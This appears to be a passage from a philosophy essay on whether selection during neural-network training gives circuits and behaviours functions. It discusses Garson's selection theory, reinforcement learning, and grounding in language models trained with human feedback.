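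error = reward + γ × (value of the best next move) − (value of this move)

Here γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose one opening move earns 1 point and ends the game, while another earns nothing but allows a second move that earns 10. Let all the values start at zero, let γ be 0.9, and let each update correct half the error. The first time the system plays the longer route, the opening move's value stays at zero and the second move's value rises to 5. The next time, the opening move's error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its value rises to 2.25. The value of the 1-point opening can never exceed 1, so the system comes to choose the opening that earns nothing by itself.

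For Butlin, the game-playing system has a goal because it makes a move for the sake of what the move leads to. AlexNet's training cannot favour an answer for its later effects. Butlin accepts that a second network, trained by supervised learning to copy the game-player's moves, could behave identically and still have no goals of its own. As with Garson's synapses, two things that do the same work can differ because of their histories.

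Butlin's account of functions has weaker requirements than Garson's. It draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that both natural selection and learning from feedback create functions. On this view, a circuit could have a function without having had a rival. Shea excludes the leaking gas hose because it did not persist through either process. He includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that reliably produce certain outcomes. Someone who accepts this reasoning can agree that circuits have functions without deciding whether circuits compete, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks the hose lacks a function because it had no rivals.

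Behaviours meet Garson's requirement of a population more easily than circuits do. Suppose a system pushes with probability 0.5, pulls with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.2. The probabilities must add up to 1, so if rewards raise the probability of pulling to 0.6, the combined probability of the other two must fall from 0.7 to 0.4. The three behaviours compete for the same occasions to act, and pulling gains at the others' expense because of its effects.

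Although AlexNet's possible answers also compete, since their probabilities add up to 1, its training is closer to being told the answer than to trial and error. Training on an image labeled "panda" raises the probability of that answer even if the network has never given it.

In both cases, selection among behaviours gives a function to something the whole network does. The circuits that produce the behaviour need not have been selected. Artiga treats selection of behaviour and selection of neural connections as two descriptions of one process, but Garson's account of addiction allows behaviour to be selected without selection of neural connections. Similarly, a network could acquire a behaviour with a function even if none of the circuits that produce it had competed with other circuits as they developed.

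### Language models and the truth

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. Butlin denies that this training gives the model goals, because the model's predictions do not affect the text that follows. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) asked whether this training could give the model functions that concern the world. They held that the lists of numbers inside a model can be about something only if the model's states carry information about the world and the model has a history that gives it a function, so that it can get things wrong.

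Coelho Mollo and Millière thought that models could meet the first requirement through text, since people write about a world they interact with. Prediction alone did not seem to meet the second, because a model succeeds by producing the right word, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. They turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, and further training makes the kinds of answer they rank highly more likely. They concluded that this training gives a model the function of making true statements.

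That conclusion depends on why people ranked the answers as they did. If they checked the facts, a model's tendency to give true answers could have survived because the answers were true. If they could not check, the tendency would have survived because the answers were convincing, since a plausible falsehood would have been ranked just as highly. A similar question arises about whether an image circuit is for detecting boats or water, except that here the answer may vary from topic to topic.

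Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggested, more cautiously, that prediction can be enough in special cases. A network trained only on records of the board game Othello came to represent the state of the board, apparently because this helped it predict legal moves. The network might therefore have a function that concerns the game as well as the notation used to record it.

In 2023 they were unsure whether training involved selection of the relevant kind, but thought learning might be enough without it. Their 2026 version puts more weight on selection. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) summarizes it as requiring that a model's internal states have a selection history that gives them the function of carrying information about the world. Human feedback selects among answers, so it does not by itself give the internal states such a history. One would also have to show that training selected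 among internal states, or that those states inherited functions from the training procedure.

Rhee accepts the general approach but thinks it leaves out how training turns the patterns of human language into numbers a model can use. In Rhee's view, any reference a model achieves is second-hand, because it depends on people who have used the words to talk about the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the problem is how to connect a model's states to things in the world, but argues that it remains unsolved.

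In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models have become more capable and more often work within systems that use tools. If reinforcement learning trains a model on tasks that use tools, the model's actions can affect its next inputs, and Butlin's case for denying goals to models that only predict text no longer applies.

### Does the theory apply only to living things?

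Garson offers the generalized theory as an account of biological function and says that failing to cover artefacts would not count against it. This is reasonable, because a newly invented can-opener is for opening cans before anyone has chosen it over a rival, and a theory that required selection would wrongly deny it that function. But the example shows only that artefacts can have functions without selection, and selection inside an artefact might still create other functions.

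Garson's parity argument suggests that a circuit can have a function because it outlasted a less useful rival, even though it isn't alive. Such a circuit has the three features that a theory of function should explain. We can distinguish its useful effect from accidental ones such as warming the chip, that effect helps explain why the circuit is there, and damage can stop the circuit from producing it. None of these features requires the circuit to be alive. If it is arbitrary to require copying when retention explains the same features, requiring life seems equally arbitrary.

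Garson also does not use the restriction in replying to the example of ball bearings duplicated by a machine. Garson could have set the example aside because ball bearings are artefacts, but argued instead that they do not form a population.

Garson could answer that the three features matter only because they reflect how biologists use the word "function", and engineers may use it differently. But Garson applies the theory to synapses partly because neuroscientists speak of synapses malfunctioning and distinguish their functions from by-products. The argument should extend to circuits in neural networks if the people who study them speak in the same way, but it need not if by "function" they mean only what a circuit currently does. The restriction reasonably limits what Garson set out to defend, but it gives no reason to think that selection in a network could not create functions.

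### Capacities that nothing optimized separately

We can easily be wrong about what a circuit's function is, however the circuit got it. Elber-Dorozko's *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* warns against assuming that every capacity we can name is the product of its own optimization process. The warning is aimed at neuroscientists who train a network on a task, find that its activity correlates with activity in the brain, and conclude that the brain does the task in the same way.

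Elber-Dorozko gives the example of a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and models it as a radiator. The model may produce the right amount of heat, but it will not explain why the bulb passes current through a thin wire inside glass. Another example is a network trained only to tell zebras from tigers, which might succeed by checking whether the animal is black and white. People are unlikely to rely on this check, because they also have to tell zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings.

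Experiments that disable parts of a system can mislead in a similar way. Elber-Dorozko describes a study that applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running three video games. The results seemed to identify transistors specific to one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, although nobody had designed any transistor for a particular game.

The same caution applies to circuits in a network that learned a thousand categories at once. If disabling a circuit leaves the network unable to tell zebras from tigers, the circuit might be for detecting stripes, or for something more general that also helps with fences and shirts. Training reduced one overall loss and did not separately optimize the distinction between zebras and tigers. Elber-Dorozko points out that biologists face a similar "grain problem", because they can describe selection pressures broadly or narrowly and have no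 principled way to choose.

Derived functions are particularly hard to specify. If training is for building whatever circuits are useful, a circuit's function could be any useful thing it does, described as broadly or narrowly as we like. A history of competition would narrow the possibilities. If a circuit that detects stripes displaced one that detected only dark patches, the difference between them would show what training had favoured. Circuits can inherit functions without having had rivals, but then we have no such comparison to show exactly what those functions are.
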